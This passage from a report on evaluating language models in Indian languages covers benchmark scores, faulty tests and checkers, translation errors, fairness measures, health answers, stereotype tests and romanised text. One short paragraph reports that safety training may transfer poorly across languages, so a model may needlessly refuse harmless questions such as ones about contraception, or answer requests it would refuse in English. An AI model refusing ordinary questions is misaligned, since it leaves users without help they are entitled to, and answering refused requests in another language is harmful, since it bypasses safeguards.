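In the MILU results later that year, GPT-4o scored 81.8% in English and an average of 74.0% in the ten Indian languages, ranging from 70.1% in Odia to 78.6% in Hindi. The cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 70.5% in English and 55.8% in the Indian languages. Its gap was almost twice as wide (14.7 points against 7.7), so a buyer who tests the large model and then deploys the small one may get worse results in Indian languages than expected. Models also did worse on arts, humanities and law than on science.

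Stronger models also have smaller gaps between Indian languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for five Claude models on professionally translated MMLU questions. The weakest got 80.1% in Hindi and 72.9% in Bengali, while the strongest got 96.7% and 95.2%.

### The source of the 45% figure for GPT-5

In June 2026, *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide*, a Bloomberg article published by ThePrint, reported that GPT-5 had scored only about 45% on a human-curated benchmark in 11 Indian languages, including Gujarati. The article didn't name the study, but its description matches *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) in every detail.

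IndicParam has 13,207 multiple-choice questions from UGC-NET, the national exam for PhD admission and university teaching posts. All come from language exam papers set between 2012 and 2018, and most are about linguistics and literature. Ten of the 11 languages are Scheduled, and the exception is Rajasthani. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 20 models tested, with 58%, 13 points ahead of GPT-5.

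| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (millions) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 1,643 | 43.4% | 52.0% |
| Marathi | 1,541 | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Gujarati | 934 | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Odia | 334 | 48.7% | 64.5% |
| Sanskrit | 17 | 54.8% | 72.4% |
| Maithili | 14 | 43.4% | 54.0% |
| Konkani | 2.8 | 39.0% | 48.4% |
| Santali | 0.8 | 40.4% | 52.9% |
| Bodo | 0.8 | 31.6% | 48.1% |
| Dogri | 0.6 | 45.7% | 54.2% |
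| Rajasthani | – | 44.6% | 66.6% |

The 45% figure is accurate, but it doesn't measure the gap between English and Indian languages, because the exams had no English version. They are also specialist exams that most native speakers would probably fail. The testers didn't ask the models to reason step by step, which might have raised their scores.

The scores hardly follow the amount of text. FineWeb2 has about 2,500 times as much Marathi as Dogri, yet GPT-5 was less than three points better in Marathi. Cross-lingual transfer from Hindi could explain this, and so could easier questions in the Dogri papers, but the test can't separate the two. The result for Bodo is clearer. Guessing would get 25%, so the share GPT-5 got right beyond guessing was:

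(31.6 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) ≈ 9%

In most languages, models did better on questions about grammar and usage than on factual ones. Gemini averaged 69.8% on grammar and usage questions and 58% on factual questions. The models' weakness on these exams therefore seems to lie more in their knowledge of the literature than of the languages, although some languages had a few dozen grammar questions at most.

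### Frontier and open models in 2026

The best models now score close to the maximum on general-knowledge questions translated into Hindi. *Idioma Hindi*, from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports scores of 94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 92 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91 for GPT-5 on a short version of Global MMLU. Newer models have since replaced all three. The top five models are only three points apart, so the test no longer separates good models. OpenAI gave the same reason for creating IndQA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still includes both Global MMLU and MILU. It also warns that the quality of the model's output varies by language.

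In October 2026, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat published a much broader set of results from running ten open models on their Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite, which combines Indian benchmarks with translations of English ones. The suite includes IndicQuest v2, a set of questions about India by Jain and colleagues. The table gives the IndicQuest v2 results, sorted by the size of the gap, along with average scores in Indian languages for mathematics and instruction following.

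| Model | India questions, English | India questions, Indian languages | Gap (points) | MATH500 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 3 | 95.2 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 65.4 | 61.8 | 4 | 97.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.6 | 57.6 | 5 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 7 | 97.2 | 61.1 |
| Sarvam-105B | 59.3 | 51.2 | 8 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
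| Sarvam-30B | 45.8 | 36.6 | 9 | 95.5 | 45.5 |
| Gnani-evon-30B | 54.7 | 45.0 | 10 | 92.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.1 | 34.2 | 10 | 92.2 | 66.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 69.8 | 56.4 | 13 | 92.6 | 63.2 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 52.9 | 28.2 | 25 | 81.1 | 53.0 |

Every model tested on IndicQuest v2 scored higher in English, by 3 to 25 points. All ten models tested on MILU 1.5, a corrected version of MILU, also scored higher in English than their average across Indian languages. Their agreement is useful because the two tests have different weaknesses. Most MILU questions differ between languages, while IndicQuest v2 uses the same questions in every language but depends on machine translation.

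The size of the gap varies by task. On MATH500, a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest models' scores varied by no more than about three points across the 12 Indian languages tested. On instruction following, where an answer counts only if it meets every requirement, such as a word limit, the leading models' scores varied by 8.5 to 11.6 points between languages.

Being good at maths doesn't make a model good at following instructions. Nemotron-3.5-Super and Sarvam-30B both scored above 95 on MATH500 but only 61 and 46 on instruction following. Someone choosing a model for a Kannada helpline would learn little from its maths score. Models built for India weren't consistently better than general ones.

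Some results in the suite probably come from faults in the testing. Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 83 on graduate-level science questions but only 15 on chemistry questions from India's engineering entrance exam, where most other models did far better. Perhaps it wrote its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

### Unanswerable questions and broken checkers

Before using MILU in their suite, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited it and dropped 3,567 questions, about 4.5% of the total. They repaired another 751.

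| Fault in MILU | Questions dropped |
|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 2,234 |
| Faulty translation | 525 |
| Missing figure or passage | 480 |
| Malformed question | 172 |
| Duplicate answer options | 156 |

Some questions in the original MILU referred to a chart that wasn't there. Others offered choices such as "statements 1 and 3" without including the statements. The three models tested on both versions scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the corrected one, and scores generally rose more in languages with more faulty questions. A two-point difference between Tamil and Telugu on the original version may therefore come from the questions rather than the model.

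That gain is small enough to be a little suspicious. If the repaired questions made no difference, a 1.5-point gain from removing 4.5% of the questions means the model scored about 33 points lower on those questions than on the rest (1.5 ÷ 0.045). Gemma-4-31B would then have got more than half of the dropped questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. Many may have contained enough clues to answer anyway, but the models may also have seen some of the questions, with answers, in training, because the exam papers had been on public websites for years.

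Errors in scoring programs are harder to notice. IndicIFEval tests instruction following with a small program, or checker, for each requirement. Its questions looked almost entirely clean, but NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found 3,188 faults when they read the checkers alongside the questions. In 2,171 cases the checker never enforced the requirement, so a model could ignore it and still pass. Another 531 came from checkers that misjudged where words begin and end in Indian scripts, probably because of the vowel-sign problem that also affects tokenizers.

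The strangest fault, with 379 cases, was in a checker that counts how often a letter appears. When the requirement named an Indian letter, the program replaced it with a random Latin one. A model that used the Devanagari letter क exactly as often as asked could fail because its answer had too few "q"s. The checker still returned a normal-looking result, so nobody would notice the fault from the scores alone. The part of IndicIFEval originally written in Indian languages had more faults than the translated part, so writing a test directly in a language doesn't make it reliable.

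### How translation changes a question

A fluent translation can still change the right answer. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had leading models translate ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with only general instructions. Several kinds of error came up repeatedly:

- **Lost negatives.** A question began "Scientists consider all of the following except". If the translation weakens or drops "except", three options become correct and the intended answer becomes wrong.
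- **Merged options.** Answers such as "decrease" and "remain the same", or "theory" and "hypothesis", can end up as the same everyday word.
- **Lost capitals.** In genetics, R and r stand for different forms of a gene. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so a translator that converts the symbols makes RR, Rr and rr identical.
- **Loose technical terms.** A substring is an unbroken piece of a text, while a subsequence can skip characters. If a translation uses one word for both, the model may write a correct program for the wrong task.
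- **Unrequested repairs.** When the English question had a mistake, the translating model sometimes fixed it, so the two languages no longer had the same test.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat then built a more careful translation process. They wrote separate instructions for each benchmark and translated each question together with its options, so that the options stayed distinct. A model judge scored each translation and accepted those that reached at least 98%. On the first attempt, 89.8% passed. A model then corrected only the marked errors in the rest, and almost half of the corrected translations passed.

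Native speakers reviewed a random fifth of the translations that the judge had accepted and found only 73.1% of them valid. Of the translations that the judge still rejected after correction, they found 45.2% acceptable. The reviewers corrected the errors they found, but nobody reviewed the other four fifths of the accepted translations. If the error rate there is the same, about a fifth of all accepted translations are still faulty (0.8 × 26.9% ≈ 21.5%).

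Many of those faults may be harmless. A common one was a technical term left in English or spelled out in the Indian script, which a model can usually understand. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the translations valid in Nepali, but only 49.2% in Urdu and 46.6% in Tamil. Yet the strongest models scored within three points of their results in other languages on the Tamil maths problems, which they could hardly have done if half the problems had been unanswerable. Reviewers may also have applied different standards, since the Nepali reviewers edited 60.3% of the translations while judging almost all of them valid.

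### Using a model to judge answers

Open-ended answers have no single correct option, and paying native speakers to judge thousands of them is expensive, so many benchmarks use a model as the judge. This is risky if the model is weak in the language. PARIKSHA (2024), by Watts and colleagues, collected more than 90,000 human preferences on the output of over 25 models for Indian languages. According to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, it found that agreement between people and model judges varies with the language and the type of evaluation. A judge that proved reliable in Hindi therefore needs a separate check in Odia.

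Changing the questions can also reverse a ranking, even with the same judge. The suite uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge its chat tests. On IndiVibe, one of these tests, Gemini gave Sarvam-105B 83.0 for usefulness and Gemma-4-31B 77.6. On a translated version of AlpacaEval, it gave Gemma 4.90 and Sarvam 4.12. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, so the judge may give higher scores to a familiar style, although Gemma also did well on tests that don't use a judge.

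A detailed marking scheme, like IndQA's, makes the judge's task easier. Deciding whether an answer mentions a particular festival requires less skill than deciding whether it is written in good Malayalam. Native speakers are still better judges of the quality of the writing.

### Testing one model in one language

An organisation that wants to know whether a model's Tamil is good enough for its work can avoid most of the problems above with the following procedure.

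1. **Collect real requests.** A few hundred questions from actual users, with private details removed, are more informative than any public benchmark. The model is also less likely to have seen them in training.
2. **Add a test with an English version.** Use one that matches the task, such as instruction following for an assistant. Native speakers should check every translated question, or at least a large random sample.
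3. **Add Indian-written questions** if the work involves local knowledge. MILU 1.5 is a better choice than the original.
4. **Test the scoring program.** Give it some answers that are known to be right and some that are known to be wrong, all in Tamil script. This would have exposed IndicIFEval's letter counter in minutes.
5. **Use the same settings in both languages.** Record the model version, the instructions, the limit on answer length and whether the model could reason before answering. Because Tamil needs more tokens, a limit that is generous in English may cut Tamil answers short.
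6. **Have at least two native speakers rate a sample of the written answers** without knowing which model wrote them. Use a model judge for the rest only if it agrees with the raters about as often as they agree with each other.

The number of questions limits how precise the result can be. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

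With 200 questions and a score of 80%, the margin is 5.5 points either way, so a two-point difference between models means very little. Asking the same questions in both languages makes the comparison more precise. Suppose there are 500 questions, of which the model gets 60 right only in English and 25 right only in Tamil:

gap = (60 − 25) ÷ 500 = 7 points

margin = 1.96 × √(60 + 25 − 35² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 3.6 points

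If the English score of 80% and the Tamil score of 73% came from two different sets of 500 questions, the gap would still be 7 points, but its margin of error would be 5.2 points. It is also useful to read each of the 60 questions that the model got right only in English, because this shows whether the problem is the model's Tamil, the translation or the scoring.

An average hides most of what a buyer needs to know, so the report on the test should also include:

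- the English score on the same questions, and the gap with its margin of error
- separate scores for each task, including the worst one
- the score that guessing would get
- the share of answers that were cut short, unreadable to the scoring program or in the wrong language
- who translated the questions and what share native speakers found valid
- how often the model judge agreed with people
- several typical failures, with English translations

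Even a thorough test of this kind covers only Tamil typed in Tamil script, so spoken Tamil and Tamil typed in Latin letters need separate tests.

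## Checking fairness and access across language communities

The tests in the previous section compare a model's scores between languages. A health service or a government department also has to decide how big a difference between language communities it will accept and find out who can't use the model at all.

### Three standards of fairness

One standard is equal quality, meaning a model should work as well in Santali as in English. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) uses the strictest form, in which a model's loss must not vary between languages. A second standard weights each language by its number of speakers, so a point gained in Hindi is worth far more than a point gained in Santali. A third compares models only by how well they do in the worst-served language. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off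 members fare.

*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) recommends choosing the model that performs best in its weakest language. The paper found that when no model was best in every language, researchers usually compared plain averages without explaining why. A plain average lets a gain in a strong language make up for a loss in a weak one. Requiring equal quality has a different flaw, since a developer can achieve it by making the model worse in its strong languages. Judging models by their weakest language avoids both problems. It is also a cautious choice for a developer who doesn't know which languages the users will speak, because even if they all speak the chosen model's weakest language, the result is better than the worst case for any other model.

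But choosing the model that scores highest in its weakest language can let a tiny community's language decide the result. If the weakest language is Sanskrit, the mother tongue of about 20,000 people, a one-point gain there outweighs a ten-point loss in Hindi. The weakest language also tends to have the smallest and least reliable test, so the choice of model may depend on a few badly translated questions.

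Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) object in *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* that such standards come mostly from Western thought, whereas Indian practice aims to repair past wrongs. India reserves college places and government jobs for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups that society long excluded. For language models, the same principle might mean spending extra on languages and dialects that schools and publishers neglected, even if spending the money on Hindi would raise average performance more.

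### Measuring fairness

Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, turned the first two standards into numbers for English and the 22 Scheduled languages. To count people, they combined usefulness with demand:

usefulness in a language = model's score ÷ best possible score (usually a person's)

demand for a language = n^τ ÷ Σ n^τ

overall usefulness = Σ (usefulness × demand)

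Here n is the number of speakers, and τ works like α in the formula for training shares. Khanuja and colleagues used τ = 1, which makes demand proportional to n.

For equality they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure differences in income. For k languages with scores x, it is:

Gini = Σ |x_i − x_j| ÷ (2 × k² × average score)

The sum runs over all pairs of languages, counting each pair in both orders. The result is 0 if all scores are equal and approaches 1 if a model works in only one of many languages.

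The table below compares three imaginary models in four languages, with scores out of 100. The speaker numbers come from Khanuja and colleagues, who included second- and third-language speakers.

| | Speakers (millions) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 691.6 | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| Tamil | 76.6 | 80 | 75 | 55 |
| Odia | 42.6 | 60 | 68 | 55 |
| Santali | 7.7 | 30 | 57 | 55 |
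| **Overall usefulness (higher is better)** | | **0.87** | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| **Gini coefficient (lower is better)** | | 0.19 | 0.07 | **0** |
| **Weakest language (higher is better)** | | 30 | **57** | 55 |

Counting speakers favours A over B, because Hindi has 84% of the speakers in this example and A's ten-point lead there outweighs its failure in Santali. The other two standards favour B. The Gini coefficient is inadequate on its own, because it gives C a perfect score for equality even though C is worse than B in every language.

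Khanuja and colleagues tested several small models of the time on four language tasks. Even the best averaged a Gini coefficient of about 0.76, which is higher than estimates of income inequality for the whole world (0.61 to 0.68). The comparison is misleading, though, because they evidently counted a language with no test as a score of zero. That sets a floor:

lowest possible Gini = 1 − (languages tested ÷ all languages)

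One of the four tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had tests in only three of the 23 languages, so the lowest possible figure was 1 − 3 ÷ 23 = 0.87. The models got 0.87 or 0.88. Question answering had tests in four languages, so the lowest possible figure was 0.83, and the models got 0.83. These figures measure the shortage of tests, because no improvement in the models could have lowered them much. Counting an untested language as zero is a reasonable way to warn that nobody knows how well a model works in it, but a report on fairness should give the number of languages tested separately from the differences in performance between them.

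The measures can also guide spending. Khanuja and colleagues trained models to find names in text, using a limited number of human-labelled examples. A model called MuRIL reached an overall usefulness of 74.1% with 1,000 examples divided equally among seven languages, compared with 70.5% with 10,000 examples in English alone.

Access depends partly on the resources needed to use a model. Khanuja and colleagues also rated models on speed and memory use on ordinary processors, where the smaller version of MuRIL beat the larger one. For models that people use over the internet, the extra tokens that some languages require have a similar effect on access.

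### Health answers

In 2023, asking a language model a health question in Hindi instead of English could get a much worse answer. In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) put 2,070 questions to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They translated the questions from English into Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, and compared each answer with one from a medical source.

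| GPT-3.5's answer, compared with the medical source | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| More complete and appropriate | 1,857 (89.7%) | 1,124 (54.3%) |
| Less complete and appropriate | 119 (5.7%) | 586 (28.3%) |
| Neither similar nor contradictory | 83 (4.0%) | 249 (12.0%) |
| Contradictory | 11 (0.5%) | 111 (5.4%) |

Contradictions were ten times as common in Hindi as in English. Hindi had the most of the four languages, followed by Chinese with 66 and Spanish with 29. When Jin and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, the answers also varied more in Hindi.

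GPT-3.5 also did the grading, so its grades may be less reliable in Hindi. Medical annotators checked 103 answers in each language. They agreed with the grade about 94% of the time in English and 84% in Hindi, but Jin and colleagues could find only one annotator for Hindi. The exact number of contradictions is therefore uncertain. But a 16% grading error rate is unlikely to explain the whole 35-point drop in the top row.

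Newer models do far better. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and carers had sent to an Indian maternal health charity. They drew the messages from about 133,000 conversations, in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. The models had to sort each message into emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information.

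When people wrote in an Indian script, most models did about as well as in English, and sometimes slightly better. But the four best models missed about a third of the emergencies in both, recognising 68% in English and 67% in Indian scripts. A fairness check that measured only the gap between languages would have passed them. Different people wrote the messages in each language, so the comparison between languages is approximate.

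Asking in English isn't necessarily better for someone who wants an answer in an Indian language. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (2026), experts rated Telugu answers to questions about maternal health. Perplexity, an AI search service, gave more fluent and relevant Telugu answers when the question was in Telugu than when it was in English. ChatGPT's answers were also marginally better when the question was in Telugu. The study compared Telugu answers only with each other, so it doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' finding that English answers were better.

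Comparisons between languages also need the same grader throughout. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded the English answers to a set of health questions, while medical experts graded the answers in other languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English, 0.69 in Korean and 0.68 in Swahili, but the different graders make it hard to tell whether English speakers got worse advice.

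### Everyday advice, false statements and refusals

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) compares the quality of everyday advice that models give in six languages. The study used 20 questions on topics such as health, education and business, based on what people ask chatbots. It collected ten answers to each question from five open models, and a language model scored the answers out of five. All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

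The judge might have been biased toward English, so Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even in Hindi translation. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers had worse content. But the test used only 20 questions, and the largest model had about 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

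The choice of language also changed the cultural setting of the advice. Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English, and the judge could still usually tell which culture's language the question had been asked in. This can be appropriate, since someone who asks in Hindi about starting a business may well want advice that fits India. But it becomes unfair if an Indian who asks in English gets advice that fits America, or if the Hindi answer is more local but less useful.

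Tuning can change which languages a model answers well in. Sarvam-m and Magistral started from the same version of Mistral Small, a European model. Sarvam-m gave better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

Weaker answers may contain false statements or just leave things out. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) measured these problems separately in answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 that people checked by hand. The smaller version included 94% of the expected keywords in English but only 51% in Hindi, and it made more errors in Hindi. The larger version was nearly as accurate in Hindi as in English (1.13 against 1.09 on a scale where lower is better), but it included only 77% of the keywords in Hindi, compared with 97% in English. A Hindi speaker using the larger version would have had no easy way to notice what was missing.

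People also use models to check claims they have heard. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) found that models did this less well in Telugu. Giving the models suitable documents improved the results considerably, even when the documents were in English, but the search tool had trouble finding relevant ones for Telugu claims. A service that relies on search to correct a model's mistakes should therefore test the search in each language.

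The gap also appears on questions about pictures, where *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) measured an average difference of 8.3 points between English and Hindi. On the questions available in all three languages, three models averaged 68.6 in English, 62.5 in Telugu and 61.5 in Hindi, so Hindi did no better than Telugu despite having more text. The models did better in Hindi than in English on one of the five English–Hindi tasks.

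When safety training carries over badly to another language, a model may refuse a harmless question, such as one about contraception, or answer a request that it would refuse in English. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* lists safety among the areas where large gaps remain, but its test suite has no safety category. Passing a safety test in English doesn't show that a model is safe in Odia, so a developer needs to repeat the test in every language and script the service accepts. Native speakers should also look for needless refusals of ordinary questions about health, law and religion.

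### Stereotype tests

A model can give equally fluent answers in two languages and still treat groups of people differently. Tests made in the United States mostly miss this in India, because they cover race but not caste, and the way they define religious minorities doesn't fit a country where Christians are 2.3% of the population.

In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), Bhatt, Dev and colleagues tested an English model that rates how positive or negative a sentence is. They took sentences from Indian English publications and changed only the name of the group, so that "Gujarati people love food" became "Kashmiri people love food". The rating should have stayed the same, but it became more negative for "Dalit", "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category), "Muslim" and "Hindu", and more positive for "Jain" and "Christian". Among the state names, Mizoram and Telangana had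 some of the most negative effects, and Rajasthan and Gujarat some of the most positive.

The result of their gender bias test depended on which names they used. They measured how strongly two multilingual models linked men's and women's names with different words. MuRIL, which Google trained on more Indian text, appeared less biased than the general model mBERT when tested with American names, but it showed more gender stereotypes when tested with Indian names. A developer who relied on the American names would have picked the more biased model for India.

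Other tests use pairs of sentences. IndiBias, by Sahoo and colleagues (2024), adapts one such American set to India and covers gender, religion and caste in English and Hindi. Each pair has a stereotypical sentence and another that names a different group. If the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence in well over half of the pairs, it has probably learned the stereotype. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes in India may reverse completely from one region to another, which a national list can't capture.

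BharatBBQ adapts an American test called BBQ, which uses questions instead of sentence pairs. Some of the questions can't be answered from the text. For example, one might mention a man from Bihar and a man from Punjab and ask which is a labourer. The right answer is that there's no way to know, and a model that picks the Bihari is relying on a stereotype. Other versions supply the missing information, to check whether the model still follows the stereotype when the text contradicts it. Questions suit chatbots better than sentence pairs do because they test what a model answers.

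AmchiBias (Barbosa and colleagues, 2026), which tests for stereotypes in Goa, is the most local of the three. It has 313 sentence pairs in English and Konkani about 37 groups, defined by caste, language, occupation, religion, region, gender, age and local or migrant status. One pair contrasts "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" with the same sentence about Gaudas, another Goan caste. GPT-4o mini proposed 370 stereotypes, and three Goans from different regions and religious communities judged which were real. Barbosa and colleagues kept the 316 that at least two recognised, turned them into sentences and removed near-duplicates.

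They tested five models that predict hidden words. To check whether the models could process each language at all, they also measured how often a model scored a meaningful sentence above a nonsensical one. On both measures, chance would give roughly 50%.

| Model | Stereotype preferred, English | Stereotype preferred, Konkani | Meaningful sentence preferred, English | Meaningful sentence preferred, Konkani |
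|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 53.4% | 50.5% | 76.4% | 43.5% |
| XLM-R | 61.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 62.3% | 50.2% | 94.6% | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 62.3% | 49.2% | 93.0% | 91.4% |

With 313 pairs, chance can move a score about 5.5 points either way. Only XLM-R, MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 show a clear preference for stereotypes, and only in English. The results for single categories are much less certain. MuRIL preferred the stereotype in 91.7% of the English pairs on religion, but there were only 12. In the 101 pairs on caste, it preferred the stereotype 67.3% of the time in English and 51.5% in Konkani.

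Some of the English preference may reflect word frequency rather than prejudice. The probability covers the whole sentence, including the name of the group, so a more common name can raise it regardless of what the rest of the sentence says. "Fishermen work tirelessly" may get a higher probability than "Seafarers work tirelessly" just because "fishermen" is the more common word. None of the five models is a chatbot, so the results don't show what a user of ChatGPT or Gemini would read.

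### Do the stereotypes come from scarce text?

The low Konkani scores are very weak evidence that mBERT and XLM-R are free of stereotypes, because these models could hardly distinguish meaningful Konkani from nonsense and so couldn't have detected a stereotype in it. IndicBERT-v2, however, ranked the meaningful Konkani sentence above the nonsense one 91.4% of the time and still showed no preference for stereotypes. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that it had learned the language but little about Goan society.

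In English, MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 showed much stronger stereotypes about groups known all over India, such as Catholics and Kshatriyas, than about groups known mainly in Goa, with differences of 16 and 20 points. This suggests that the stereotypes came from text about India in general, and a shortage of Konkani text can't have produced them.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that a sentiment model trained on English rated sentences about Dalits and Muslims more negatively. Barbosa and colleagues describe an English-only test called Indian-BhED, in which language models reproduced Indian stereotypes about caste and religion more strongly than Western ones about race and gender. This may be because developers have worked harder to remove the Western stereotypes.

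English text about India is enough to teach a model Indian stereotypes. More text from India may even strengthen them, as it apparently did with MuRIL and Indian names. None of these experiments compared the same model trained with and without the additional text, so the cause isn't certain. Even so, developers can't count on a larger Hindi or Konkani corpus to reduce prejudice by itself. It will probably improve the model's answers, but it may also teach the model enough of the language to express stereotypes that earlier tests couldn't detect.

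A shortage of text also does harm because some communities appear in it almost only through other people's descriptions. Bhatt and colleagues cite research that found news coverage of lower castes focused on violence, conflict and prejudice and left out the rest of their lives. Filters meant to remove low-quality pages can make this worse if they also remove text in dialects their designers didn't consider.

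### Typing in Latin letters

Most benchmarks use Indian scripts, but many people write Indian languages in Latin letters. Khullar and colleagues found that this was the usual choice in the Hindi, Telugu and Punjabi WhatsApp messages they sampled.

| Language | Messages in the sample | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 860 | 82% |
| Telugu | 523 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 356 | 64% |
| Kannada | 463 | 45% |
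| Nepali | 212 | 41% |
| Marathi | 418 | 39% |

Every model did worst on these romanised messages. The leading models' F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were 1 to 8 points lower on average than for messages in Indian scripts. The gap reached 24 points for some models in Nepali. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points.

People who write in Latin letters may also write about different problems, or write less carefully. To rule that out, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health questions into each language in both scripts. The romanised versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average.

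The most common failure was to label a message as having insufficient information. The four best models did this with 12.8% of the non-emergency messages in Indian scripts and 25.2% of the romanised ones. One romanised Hindi message asked what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o recognised it as a general question but still labelled it too vague, although it had handled a similar Marathi question in Devanagari correctly. The models recognised emergencies almost as often in Latin letters (65.4%) as in Indian scripts (66.8%). When they missed a romanised emergency, they were more likely to label it unclear, and less likely to label it harmless, than when they missed one in an Indian script. Labelling an emergency unclear is probably the less dangerous mistake if a nurse reads the unclear messages.

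Converting the message to an Indian script before classifying it removed most of the gap. This table shows F1 scores for both models, with GPT-4o doing the conversion for each.

| Message given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Originally in an Indian script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| In Latin letters | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| In Latin letters, translated into English first | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| In Latin letters, converted to an Indian script first | 80.1 | 78.0 |

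This is an easy way to repair an existing service, though it requires an extra request for each message. It also worked better than translating into English, perhaps because translation changes the meaning slightly.

A developer who is still training a model can add romanised text instead. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tried this in Malayalam with NPI-v1, the translated corpus described in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*. They continued training a small NVIDIA model on different mixtures of text, then tested it on romanised Malayalam versions of MILU and of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

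| Training text | MILU, romanised | GSM8K, romanised |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.3 | 19.6 |
| Indian-language web text | 45.7 | 21.9 |
| Web text and NPI-v1 in Malayalam script | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| Web text and romanised NPI-v1 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B, for comparison | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The model trained on text in Malayalam script scored 78.5 on maths problems in that script but 30.1 on romanised ones, so someone typing in Latin letters couldn't use most of its ability. The romanised score rose to 73.1 when the training mixture included romanised text. The two mixtures also differed in other ways, so NVIDIA and AI4Bharat don't attribute the whole gain of 43 points to script, and they trained each version only once. Software romanised the training text, and if it also romanised the test, the spelling would have been more regular than in real messages. The gain is likely to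 be smaller with actual users.

Including romanised text in training seems to do little harm to people who use Indian scripts. In a separate test with several languages, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat replaced about a ninth of the Indian-language training text with romanised text, and scores in Indian scripts changed by no more than 0.6 points.

People who type in Latin letters usually want replies in them too, and in some languages models seem to write romanised text less well than they read it. For *IndicTalk* (2026), a corpus of simulated conversations, graduate students scored samples in nine languages on a scale up to five. The romanised versions scored lower in eight languages, with the largest difference in Kannada (3.0 against 4.3). Hindi was the exception, at 4.4 in Latin letters and 4.0 in Devanagari. Each language and script had only ten conversations, so the small differences mean little.

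### Speech

Someone who can't read or type may still be able to speak to a model, if software can turn the speech into text accurately. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

Like the F1 score for written answers, word error rate heavily penalizes languages such as Telugu and Malayalam, where one wrong ending makes a whole long word count as an error. Character error rate, which counts letters and signs instead of words, reduces the problem. A buyer's comparison of Hindi with Malayalam should include both rates.

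Code-mixed speech is also hard to score because the same word can be written in two scripts. Suppose a caller says मुझे कल doctor को दिखाना है ("I have to see a doctor tomorrow"). If the software writes "doctor" in Devanagari and the reference transcript has it in Latin letters, the scoring program counts one error in six words, or 17%, although the software recognised every word correctly. Testers need to accept both spellings. Otherwise, the speech of people who mix Hindi and English will seem harder to recognise than it is, and the real errors will be difficult to find among the false ones.

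Dialect differences can disappear in an average. If 80% of the recordings are in standard Hindi with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are in Bhojpuri with a rate of 30%, the average is:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

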